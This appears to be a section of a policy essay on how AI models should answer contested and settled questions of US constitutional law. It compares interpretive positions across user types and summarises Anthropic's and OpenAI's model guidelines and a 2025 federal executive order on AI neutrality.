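The positions conflict most when the law is settled. The table shows what each position, applied strictly, would require of a model.

| Position | Settled question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| State binding law | Give the rule | Report that no rule binds, and describe the disagreement |
| Endorse no reading | Describe the rule as one view among several | Describe the disagreement |
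| Adopt the user's method | Give that method's result, even if courts must rule otherwise | Give that method's result |
| Keep models out | Leave the interpretation to people | Leave the interpretation to people |

On an open question, the first two positions call for almost the same answer. The right answer also depends on who is asking. For example, the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Nathan* allows public schools in Texas to post the Ten Commandments in every classroom, while in Arkansas a trial court's ruling against a similar law is on appeal.

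Parents need to know the current law in their state, and an essay on the founding era would not help them. In Texas, they mainly need to know that the school may put up the poster for now and that other families have asked the Supreme Court to intervene. In Arkansas, they need to know about the trial court's ruling and the appeal, and should check whether the ruling covers their child's school district.

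A law student preparing for a seminar needs an essay on whether *Stone v. Graham* survived the end of the *Lemon* test, with the best argument on each side. If the student asks for an originalist analysis, the model should provide one and say which version it is using. It should still mention that *Nathan* binds federal trial courts in Texas, or the student may think an argument is the current rule.

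A lawyer challenging the posters in a Texas federal court wants a one-sided argument that *Nathan* is wrong, so a balanced answer would be a poor draft. The draft must still cite *Nathan* because of the duty of candour. In Arkansas, the same lawyer could argue that *Stone* already binds the court.

A federal trial judge in Texas must follow *Nathan*, and a model can properly say so. A judge in Arkansas has a real choice. A model could find the conflicting opinions and summarise the arguments for that judge, but if it recommended a ruling, Pruss and Allen's objections would apply in full.

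A model often can't tell which of these people it is answering. The answer that suits the parent is the safest default, because lawyers, judges and students are more likely to know that they can ask for something else.

### When the Court has prescribed a method

On some questions, the law requires courts to use a particular method of interpretation. Since 2022, courts have had to apply the history-and-tradition test to most church-state disputes. A model that stayed neutral between this test and the older endorsement test would misstate the law, because courts can no longer choose between them.

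A model can still report that the method is disputed. Three justices dissented in *Kennedy*, and judges who accept the test disagree about how to apply it. A careful answer would separate what courts must do from what they still dispute, and would not treat *Kennedy* as requiring judges to use founding-era history for every other part of the Constitution.

A researcher could test whether a model is following the law or favouring a theory by asking it constitutional questions that current doctrine resolves by different methods. The model should apply a historical test to a coach's prayer and strict scrutiny to a tax exemption that prefers some denominations over others. If it gets both right but volunteers criticism only of the historical test, that is some evidence that it favours a theory, though its training text may also contain more criticism of that test.

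### Whether current law crowds out arguments for change

In 2024, a government lawyer using a model that reported only current law would have learned that the President could not dismiss an FTC commissioner at will. That was correct under *Humphrey's*, but lawyers who built on later justices' criticism of the case persuaded the Court to overrule it in 2026. A lawyer who never hears of such criticism is less likely to argue for a change in the law. Models may make this worse if their answers tend to favor existing arrangements, as the University of Waterloo study found for climate policy.

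This is a good reason to mention dissents, but not on every question. A couple who hear that some justices think *Obergefell* was wrong might conclude that their marriage is in danger, although the Court declined to hear a challenge in November 2025. A model would do better to mention a challenge when it could soon affect the user, for instance because courts are divided or a petition is pending. Advocates and students should get the dissents regardless. No published experiment seems to have measured whether answers limited to current law make lawyers less willing to argue for change.

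### What developers and the US government ask for

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says its model, Claude, should by default give balanced information on political questions, avoid volunteering political opinions and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. Claude should also be accurate on sensitive topics, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". This test is hard to apply to law. Americans have no moral consensus on abortion, for example, yet *Dobbs* binds every court in the country. The most sensible reading is that Claude should state *Dobbs* accurately as the law and be balanced about whether the Court was right.

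Anthropic also allows Claude to answer within a framework that is clear from the context. Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, so it could also give an originalist reading to someone who asks for one. Anthropic urges more care where such an answer could cause harm, as with alternative medicine, and the clinic owner's question probably calls for that care. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, so Claude should not stay neutral when the law is clear. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn off the balanced default for uses such as debate practice, and could presumably do the same for a tool that drafts briefs.

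OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Some rules are fixed, some are defaults that a user can override explicitly, and some are guidelines that context alone can override. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI describes most of the Spec as guidelines that users and developers can change, and acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow it.

The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the headings of a 2025 version of the spec and who can override each one. Users can override the defaults "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Only a developer can override "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which would normally cover legal advice. Under these rules, a ChatGPT user could ask for a one-sided originalist argument, but only a developer, such as a company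 building a legal product, could remove the limit on legal advice.

In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). This guidance may matter more for accuracy about the law than any rule about balance. In the Magesh study, a question that assumed the undue-burden test still applied may have led a research product to state overruled law.

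President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the models that federal agencies buy to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty and to be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents about how their models work. The order applies only to the executive branch, so it does not govern what judges use.

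None of these rules on balance and neutrality covers how a model should choose between legal doctrines. The federal order comes closest to creating a practical problem, because it leaves unclear whether a theory of interpretation counts as an ideology. If an agency's model correctly states the ruling in *Slaughter* and then adds, without being asked, that the dissent had the better reading of history, agency officials would have to decide whether that comment is a partisan judgement or an ordinary legal opinion.
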